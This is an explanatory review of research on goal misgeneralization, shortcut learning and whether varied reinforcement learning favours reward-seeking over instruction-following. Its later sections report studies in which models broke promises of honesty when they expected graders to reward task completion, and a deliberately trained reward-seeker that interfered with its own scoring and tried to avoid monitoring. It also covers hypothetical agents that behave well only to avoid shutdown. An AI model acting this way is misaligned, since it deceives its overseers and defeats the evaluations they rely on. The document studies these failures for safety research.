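In training, c = l in every episode, so the two policies choose every action with the same probability. Any measure of error that depends only on those probabilities is equal for both, however many episodes there are. Reinforcement learning doesn't change this. The camera depends on the request and not on the arm, so from the same starting position both policies take the same actions, reach the same situations and earn the same rewards.

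Bayes' rule expresses the tie in terms of probability. After training on data D, the odds between the two policies are

P(π_words | D) / P(π_camera | D) = [P(D | π_words) / P(D | π_camera)] · [P(π_words) / P(π_camera)].

The first fraction on the right is exactly 1, so the odds stay where they were before training. More tasks do eliminate other rules, but that raises the chances of both the instruction rule and the camera rule by the same factor. Suppose the robot initially has a 1% chance of learning the instruction rule, a 4% chance of learning the camera rule, and a 95% chance of learning some rule that fails on at least one task. If varied training eliminates all the rules that fail, the first two chances rise 20-fold, to 20% and 80%.

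Comparing environments doesn't help either. In each environment e, and for any number w that multiplies the outputs,

Rᵉ(w·π_words) = Rᵉ(w·π_camera).

The penalty in invariant risk minimization depends only on how this error changes with w, so it is the same for both policies at any strength. Zhou and colleagues use a similar tie to prove that no amount of data identifies the invariant features when environments don't differ. Invariant causal prediction also fails to identify the request, but it doesn't select the camera's direction instead. The set containing only the request and the set containing only the camera's direction both pass its test, and because they have no feature in common, the procedure returns no features.

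A penalty on the network's weights can distinguish the policies if one needs larger weights or more stored information than the other. But the penalty favours the policy that needs less, and the episodes don't determine whether that is the policy the designers want.

Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a more worrying pair of systems. One does its task as intended, while the other pursues a different goal but behaves well throughout training because it knows its designers may shut it down if it doesn't. The two have identical training records, even if the score is always correct. Which one training produces depends on the learner's built-in biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

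### One counterexample in 100,000

Now suppose the evaluator forgets to turn the camera in one episode out of 100,000. A million episodes then contain about ten in which the words and the camera indicate different objects, and only those ten provide evidence about which to follow.

A robot that always follows the camera has an error rate of 0.001%. If training uses cross-entropy, the camera rule does best by predicting the filmed object with 99.999% confidence, which gives an average loss of about 0.000125, while the instruction rule can reach zero. With 1,000 episodes in each training step, about 990 of the 1,000 steps include no counterexample. If the episodes cover a thousand tasks, at least 990 of the tasks have none. Ten million episodes would contain a hundred counterexamples, but the difference in average loss between the two rules would be the same.

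If a learner had to choose between only these two rules, ten counterexamples would be plenty. Each is 100,000 times as likely under the instruction rule, and the whole dataset is about 10⁵⁴ times as likely. But a network can also follow the camera and memorise the ten exceptions, perhaps by incidental details of the images, such as a shadow on the table. That rule fits every episode perfectly too, so the data can't distinguish it from the instruction rule. Picking out ten episodes from a million takes only about 180 bits. If the instruction rule takes over 180 bits more to store than the camera rule, the camera rule with its ten exceptions is the more compact of the two.

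Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how this happens. They trained a model on examples with three parts: a correct feature, a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and random noise unique to each example. The cue had a larger scale, so the model learned it first. Without the noise, the model then shifted to the correct feature to fit the exceptions, where the cue disagreed with the label. With the noise, it used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Once the training error reached zero, training no longer pushed the model to learn the correct feature, and it did badly on new exceptions. For linear models, Bayat and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the cue is right only slightly more than half the time, provided the noise has enough dimensions and the cue's scale is large enough.

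*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. If so, the robot should learn to follow a perfectly reliable instruction, which has no exceptions, rather than the camera, which has ten. But if its speech recogniser mishears one request in a thousand, following the words leaves about 1,000 episodes to memorise, compared with ten for following the camera. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons is critical for memorising such exceptions, and that networks that memorise them get them right in training but often fail on new ones.

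Bayat and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight in training to examples that a network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. On the Waterbirds pictures, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 66% to 88% without background labels. However, the method only works if the training data contains some exceptions to the correlation, and these are far more common in Waterbirds than one in 100,000.

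Regret-based training, which seeks out levels where the agent falls short of the best possible score, can work with much rarer counterexamples than ordinary training needs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three grid-world games in which between one level in 100,000 and one in ten was a counterexample, meaning a level that separated the true goal from the proxy. Ordinary training needed counterexamples to make up about 10% of levels in two games and 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method learned the true goal in all three games at every share above zero, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score in each level. With cruder estimates of that score, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. When there were no counterexamples, regret-based training could succeed only if it could create some by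 editing levels.

### Why some cues never vary

Whether designers can supply the missing counterexamples depends on why the cue is fixed. Often nobody has thought to vary it, as when all of training uses a single camera angle or prompt format. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?", although the prompt's instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

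In another of their examples, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

Cues of this sort are easy to break once someone notices them. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was.

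Other cues stay fixed because producing a counterexample would do too much harm. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Doctors can't withhold treatment to produce X-rays without drains, although they could collect X-rays taken before treatment.

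Shah and colleagues imagine a much more dangerous case, a programming system that learns from programmers' judgements of which of two pieces of its code is better. People click "merge" to accept code that is good enough. The system ends up pursuing those clicks instead of good code, but this makes no difference at first, because the best way to get a click is to write useful code. To find out which of the two it pursues, someone would have to give it a real opportunity to get clicks through theft and bribery. A simulated opportunity would be safer, but if every such opportunity in training is simulated, the signs of simulation become a cue that never varies.

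Designers can't control some conditions. Shah and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. The assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever kind of meeting the user prefers. They point out that there is also no major world war during training and that, in rich countries, clean water is cheap. Designers could describe a pandemic or a war in a training episode, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

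Finally, some cues are fixed by the nature of training. Every episode that changes the agent is a training episode, and in reinforcement learning it is also scored. Designers can't add a counterexample, because any episode they added would be a training episode too. They can, however, vary the signs that might let an agent tell training from deployment, such as the evaluator's camera.

Training also has to start with an unskilled agent. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fit both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

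### What decides between equally good cues

When two rules fit the data equally well, the learner's biases determine which one it learns. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured these biases by training networks to sort pictures of simple shapes into three classes. In the training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation each identified the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined the features in new ways, so that each answer showed which feature a network had used.

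All three network designs relied much more on colour than on the other features. Two of them sorted the new pictures by colour almost every time, and their choices matched the other features only a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When colour no longer indicated the class, the networks relied mainly on size.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this by complexity. They looked for the smallest network that could learn to classify by each feature, and needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This order largely matches the networks' preferences. Simple rules seem to occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to arrive at one. According to earlier theory that they cite, the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about

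2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each ten bits of extra length lower this limit about a thousandfold. For the robot, this favours the camera if its direction is easier to extract from an image than the object's name is from a sentence.

Factors other than simplicity also influence which features a network relies on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw input. In its version of the coloured digits, colour accounted for 25% of the variation. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a network relies less on a cue that was unreliable early in training. If so, designers who can include only a few counterexamples should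 probably use them early.

Chance can also affect which feature an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem or a red line. The agents chose the gem, suggesting a preference for colour over shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel of a digital image, so an agent can detect the line through either. Offered the yellow gem or a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although they differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel.

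In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the ranking barely changed between random starts. A likely reason is that colour is much simpler than shape or orientation, whereas the red and green channels are about equally simple.

### Finding several rules and asking which is right

If several rules fit the data, designers can try to find more than one of them and then collect the evidence that separates them. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does this with a network that has several outputs, or heads. Their example is a classifier whose training pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. Training makes every head f_i accurate on the labelled pictures, but also makes the heads' answers statistically independent on a second set of pictures without labels. Apart from a term that keeps the mix of answers reasonable, it minimises

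Σᵢ error(fᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ(x′); fⱼ(x′)),

where x′ is an unlabelled picture and I is mutual information. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't do, because two heads that always give opposite answers rely on the same feature. If the unlabelled set includes cows on sand, one head can come to judge by the animal and another by the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head wins.

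Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds where every labelled water bird appears over water and every labelled land bird over land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. With four labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

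However, DivDis needs unlabelled pictures in which the correlation fails. For the robot, someone would have to turn the camera away from the requested object in a number of scenes, but say what the robot should do in only a few of them. If nobody suspects the camera and it always faces the requested object in the unlabelled scenes too, the two rules never disagree. Making models disagree is also hard. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some of the usual losses for this purpose don't reliably find the greatest possible disagreement.

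Choosing which scenes to label makes a large difference when rules rarely disagree. If two rules disagree in one scene out of 100,000, labelling scenes at random takes 100,000 labels on average to reach the first one that distinguishes them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that instead requests whichever label would eliminate the most remaining rules.

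Some newer methods also create the situations they ask about. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) samples several reward functions that might explain a person's choices so far and works out how an agent would behave under each one. It then designs new environments and asks the person to compare those behaviours in them. On navigation tasks, it learned people's preferences from fewer questions than earlier methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) looks for features that a person's teaching left unclear, then asks about those. Both methods can consider only features their designers included, so neither would ask about the camera unless someone had listed it.

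Shah and colleagues discuss keeping many rules that fit the data and having the system defer to a person whenever the rules disagree. A robot that stopped when the words and the camera conflicted would be safe, if sometimes unhelpful. But so many rules fit any dataset that a system might hardly ever act if it needed all of them to agree.

### Does learning language first give the instruction a head start?

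Most instructed robots begin with a network that has already been trained on a great deal of text. That text contains many requests and responses, and little that would suggest fetching whatever a camera faces, so the network probably starts with a prior that favours following the instruction. If the odds in favour of following the instruction are 1,000 to one before robot training, they should still be 1,000 to one after a million episodes in which the instruction and the camera agree, because those episodes give no evidence for one rule over the other.

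A head start also protects only against an exact tie in the evidence. Suppose the speech recogniser sometimes mishears while the camera still faces the right object, and each such episode favours the camera by two to one. Ten of these episodes together favour the camera by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one, which cancels the whole head start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Some kinds of pretraining made the models better behaved at first, but after fine-tuning on narrow datasets that encourage misbehaviour, these models were about as badly misaligned as the others.

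In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which of two rules a pretrained language model follows when both fit every fine-tuning example. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 200 sums in which the answer was always both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. On new sums where the rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

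Stating the right rule before every training example hardly helped, because the examples fitted both rules. When the statement was left out at test time, the model used the intended number 54% of the time if that was the first number and 52% if it was the second. Gao and colleagues then changed the training objective to reward correct answers that followed a true statement of the rule and penalise the same answers after a false one. This raised the scores to 96% and 100%. The examples were the same, so the information that distinguished the two rules came from the people who wrote the statements.

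A robot model can represent what an instruction means without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify, with over 99% accuracy, the type of prompt from the internal states of several robot models. Yet the models mostly ignored the prompt when the scene already indicated the task. In one test, a robot told not to do a task did it anyway in 97% of trials. *When Vision Overrides Language* suggests that robot training may weaken the language ability a model starts with, because the instructions are less varied than the images and actions.

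The size of the head start is also hard to judge from ordinary scores. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on geometric questions about cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new kind of question whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had done about equally well in pretraining and most had learned the new task well within each group (median accuracy 89%).

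Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to match a good model's internal states raised their accuracy on mixed questions to about 28%, while training them to match its outputs left their accuracy near 7%. Designers who rely on a head start from language therefore have to test for it directly. For example, they could turn the camera away from the requested object in a few trials and record which object the robot fetches.

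## Does more varied training favour seeking reward over following instructions?

Designers can point the evaluator's camera away from the requested object, but they can't remove scoring from reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from the score. Whether the agent fetches a cup, repairs a program or answers a medical question, a grader judges the result, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests or another AI model. "Do what will score well" therefore applies to every task in training, just as "do what the instruction says" does.

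An agent can earn high scores without taking into account how it is scored. A robot, for example, may simply have learned to find the requested object and carry it over. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. Such a model may seek a high score for its own sake, or to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later.

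### Where the two rules come apart

Suppose the evaluator counts an attempt as a success if a photograph shows the requested object next to the person. The usual way to get such a photograph is to bring the object to the person. But the robot could also hold the object close to the lens, so that the object appears to be next to the person.

A reward-seeking robot still has to use the request, because the grader rewards a different object each time. If someone changes "bring the cup" to "bring the bowl" in the same scene, the robot switches to the bowl, so it passes the test that exposes a robot that relies on the kitchen tiles. Training with conflicting requests in every scene won't prevent reward-seeking, because the robot already uses the instruction as evidence of what the grader wants.

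To compare the scores of the two rules, let f be the share of training tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the instruction asks for. Let g be the share where a reward-seeking agent misjudges the grader. Assume that the agent that follows instructions fails only in the first group and the reward-seeking agent only in the second. The reward-seeking agent's lead in average score is then

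f − g.

If the grader is never wrong and the agent never misjudges it, seeking reward and following instructions tie, as the instruction and the camera did. If the grader is wrong in 5% of tasks and the agent misjudges it in 2%, seeking reward is three percentage points ahead, and adding ten thousand tasks in the same proportions doesn't change that. More variety helps instruction-following only if it makes graders more accurate or harder to predict.

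In CoinRun, moving the coin made running to the end of the level a losing strategy. No similar change works against a reward-seeking agent, because it looks for whatever earns reward and would follow the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue against relying on more varied training data for this reason, since an agent that correctly anticipates its grader gets a high score however the tasks vary.

The difference between seeking reward and following instructions matters once training is over. If nobody scores the robot's work, "do what will score well" no longer specifies an action. If the grader is still there but easy to fool, the rule favours work that looks right, even if it is wrong.

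### A toy model of two ways to earn reward

A tie or a small lead doesn't show that training will actually produce a reward-seeking agent. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to work out when it should. The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L,

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. *Physics of RL* calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill. For a programming agent, S might reflect how well it works out what the tests check, and L how well it has learned to fix one type of bug.

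All three quantities can rise in training. The agent starts with a very small p but with S greater than L, so reasoning about reward scores better at first. Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as that advantage lasts. But the agent practises its local skill in nearly every attempt, which can raise L, and the advantage disappears once L reaches S.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting value of p matters so much. If training follows the gradient of R, and p is a sigmoid function of an underlying weight, then

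dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²(S − L),

where η is the learning rate. Because of the p², a rare habit grows very slowly. At p = 1% it grows about 80 times more slowly than at 10%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also uses a toy model to illustrate such rich-get-richer dynamics.

While p is small, the equation implies that 1/p falls at the rate η(S − L). Let A be the total of η(S − L) over the time the local skill takes to catch up. Reward-seeking that starts with probability p₀ becomes common only if A is at least about 1/p₀, which is 100 when p₀ is 1%.

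Now suppose the agent trains in N environments. The habit of reasoning about reward transfers perfectly between them, so success with it in one environment strengthens it in all the others. Local skills don't transfer at all. The push towards reward-seeking is then N times as strong, while each local skill takes as long as before to catch up. The condition becomes roughly

N · A ≥ 1/p₀.

If A is 2, reward-seeking needs about 50 environments to win out over following instructions when its starting probability is 1%, and about 5,000 when it is 0.01%. *Physics of RL* calls this minimum number of environments the critical diversity. In its model too, critical diversity plotted against starting probability is close to a straight line on log-log axes. So a model that hardly ever thinks about reward at the start can still end up doing so habitually if training is varied enough.

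*Physics of RL* also simulated environments that differed from one another. It placed up to 10,000 of them at different points in an abstract space, made transfer weaker between distant ones, and gave each its own starting values and learning rates. Reward-seeking still increased with diversity, provided that it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

### What the toy model assumes

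The conclusion depends heavily on both conditions. If the agent can already do the tasks well, thinking about the grader helps it little, and if it is bad at guessing what the grader will reward, S may be lower than L from the start.

The condition about transfer matters even more here. If local skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, and all environments are alike, then adding environments also makes the local skills catch up N times faster, so A shrinks to A/N. The factor N cancels, so diversity doesn't affect which habit wins.

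In the model, everything that isn't reward-seeking is local skill, including following instructions. But an agent that has learned to understand "bring the cup" in one kitchen can use that understanding in another, and the case for training on many tasks depends on such transfer. A reader of *Physics of RL* raised a similar objection about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The model therefore supports the general claim that varied training favours habits that transfer, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking transfers best.

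Another reader wanted the model to include how much effort each skill takes. If an agent has to know how to do a task before it can satisfy the grader, reasoning about the grader is extra work beyond the local skill, and training might never favour it. But one general habit might be easier to learn than thousands of separate skills. *Physics of RL* acknowledges other simplifications, such as sorting every attempt into one of two types and not letting either skill improve the other.

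The idea behind the toy model comes from the behavioural selection model described by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In that model, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, though built-in priors also affect which pattern wins. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motives that lead to equally well-rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that any of these motives will arise. Inoculation prompting may prevent them by telling the model during training that exploiting a flawed task is acceptable there. An agent that follows its instructions can then score as well as one that seeks reward, which amounts to lowering f in the earlier comparison.

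### Which traits spread during training

A more general theory would start from any trait of a model and calculate whether training makes it more common. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, published such a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been qualitative. The researchers checked the framework on several models and several reinforcement learning setups.

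The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Keeping the computing power fixed separates the effect of variety from the effect of more training. For example, with 100,000 attempts, an agent gets 10,000 tries at each of ten tasks, but only 100 at each of a thousand. A skill that works in just one task therefore gets a hundredth of the practice when there are a thousand tasks, while a habit that works in every task is still practised in all 100,000 attempts. The objection about arithmetic applies here too, since following instructions also works across environments.

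Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for the change in a trait at each step of training. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows the trait, and T the average of s over the model's responses. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a response. If a response's trait score doesn't itself change, then

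ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. A trait becomes more common if training makes the responses that show it more likely, even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads this way without being a target of the reward.

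Suppose that 10% of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader, and that 80% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the others. A training step makes every successful response 10% more likely and every failed one about 16% less likely. The share of responses that include this reasoning then rises from 10% to about 10.5%, whether or not the reasoning contributed to their success.

The same equation shows that varied tasks can stop a trait from spreading if it is correlated with success in some tasks and failure in others. Suppose that in a second environment, only 40% of the responses that reason about the grader succeed, again compared with 60% of the others. The same kind of training step lowers their share there to about 9.6%, so equal training in both environments leaves the share nearly unchanged. A trait that is correlated with success in every task keeps spreading.

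Soubki and colleagues first confirmed the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each training run included 1,600 questions, and the share of suggestions that were right varied from 10% to 90% across runs.

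When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Doing the sum would have earned full reward on every question, while following suggestions that were right half the time would have earned only half the reward. But copying a suggestion may be much easier for a small model than doing arithmetic. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. All the questions were of one type, so the experiment is evidence about how reinforcement learning spreads reliance on a cue, but it didn't test whether more varied tasks would have prevented this.

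### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows instructions, researchers need cases where the grader rewards something other than what people want. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable way to do this, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

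The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They trained two copies of the model, each on a set of documents about what its grader and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred. The sets differed only in which party had which preference. For example, one set described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, and the other described the reverse. Both copies then did the same task without any mention of these preferences in the prompt, so the researchers could attribute any difference in behaviour to what each copy believed.

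This is an intervention, like pointing the camera at the wrong object. It changes only the model's beliefs about who prefers what, and keeps the instruction and the task the same.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one programming task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

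| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well, and far less honest when it expected honesty to score badly. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty would therefore have made the late version look more honest. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

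The documents that described honesty as well rewarded changed the late version's behaviour. After reading the other set, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so the results are not evidence that this set made it dishonest. For the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

A second set of tests used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to write text in double quotes. Across 14 evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed little during the run, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

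Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Changing the belief about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average in the original model and by 86 points in the models that had learned to cheat. Training on flawed graders had evidently made the models more sensitive to graders in general, including in tests that didn't involve cheating.

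These results concern the amount and quality of reinforcement learning. The late version of o3 had gone through more training than the early one. Nobody trained a comparison model for just as long on fewer kinds of task, so the experiment can't show whether variety contributed to the increase.

More reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The effect did not appear. Some other feature of a model or its training must therefore matter too. Going by the toy model, it would make sense to compare how flawed the graders were and how often each model reasoned about them at the start.

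### Misconduct that depends on signs of a grader

If reward-seeking spreads because graders are sometimes wrong, then training only on flawed tasks should make it spread especially well. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). They trained a model as large as Claude Opus, one of the company's biggest, on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. The environments came from Anthropic's actual training, so their flaws were unintended.

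In simulated tests, the resulting model broke rules in serious ways to complete its tasks, interfered with its own scoring and tried to avoid monitoring. But it behaved well in tests with no clear sign of a grader. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the experiment, the model refused ordinary users' harmful requests, as the regular Opus did. When the researchers told it that someone would grade its work and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

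Signs of a grader changed this model's behaviour. The 80 environments evidently had enough in common for the model to learn something that it applied to new graded tasks but not to ungraded ones.

This is surprising because skills from graded training do carry over to ordinary use, which is why companies do so much of it. Astral Codex Ten discusses two explanations. The writer nostalgebraist distinguishes quick habits, such as an irritating style of writing, from plans that take many steps. Habits would carry over to ungraded tasks, but the misconduct would not, because it is a plan for getting a good score and those tasks have no score. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more weight on the type of grader. An agent can trick a program that checks answers, but it can only flatter a grader that judges quality, and Schulman suggests that models treat people as graders that judge quality.

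Either explanation would make the result somewhat reassuring, but the boundary between graded and ungraded work isn't sharp. A programmer who asks for a software change often has automatic tests as well, and to a model this may look just like training. Designers can hide the signs of a grader in some training tasks. In tasks where the signs are obvious, they can penalise misconduct if they have a reliable way to detect it. A reward-seeking agent would then have to guess when someone is checking, although it could still learn to assume that someone always is.

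The experiment gives little information about the effect of task diversity. The environments were varied, but the researchers had chosen them for a shared flaw, so cheating was rewarded in all 80, and f in the earlier comparison was very high. A more ordinary mixture would include many tasks with accurate graders, where cheating wouldn't raise the reward and might lower it.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

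The best evidence that varied reinforcement learning can improve a model's conduct comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues created conversations to test 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, across 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

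The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on tests and medical safety, among other things. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

This study shows that varied reinforcement learning can spread general habits other than seeking reward, though the toy model alone might suggest that only reward seeking would spread. A small share of the training data can be enough. If truthfulness earns reward in medicine, law and engineering, it also correlates with success across environments.

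Two further experiments help separate the effect of variety from that of the reward. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they compared, whereas rewarding the desirable traits had significantly improved seven. The varied conversations alone were therefore not enough, at least at 5% of the data. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the two models were trained on the same situations and differed only in the standard for a good response.

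In the second experiment, the new conversations were all about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. In a test with programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. So training on a single subject area was enough to improve conduct in others. The researchers did not compare one area with twelve on the full set of evaluations, so more variety may still help.

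The improvements also persisted when a prompt encouraged bad medical advice. The ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained with the new conversations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. After further training on bad medical advice, the model trained with the new conversations also kept more of its good conduct in other areas than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the difference.

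High scores on these evaluations still can't show why the model behaves well. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on evaluations of good conduct because it works out what they reward. A model could have learned from the new conversations that graders reward honesty, and behave honestly wherever it expects a grader. The lower rate of cheating is some evidence against this, since a model that sought only to pass the programming tests would have kept cheating. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the improved model on documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards. If the model is honest for reasons other than reward, both copies should stay honest.
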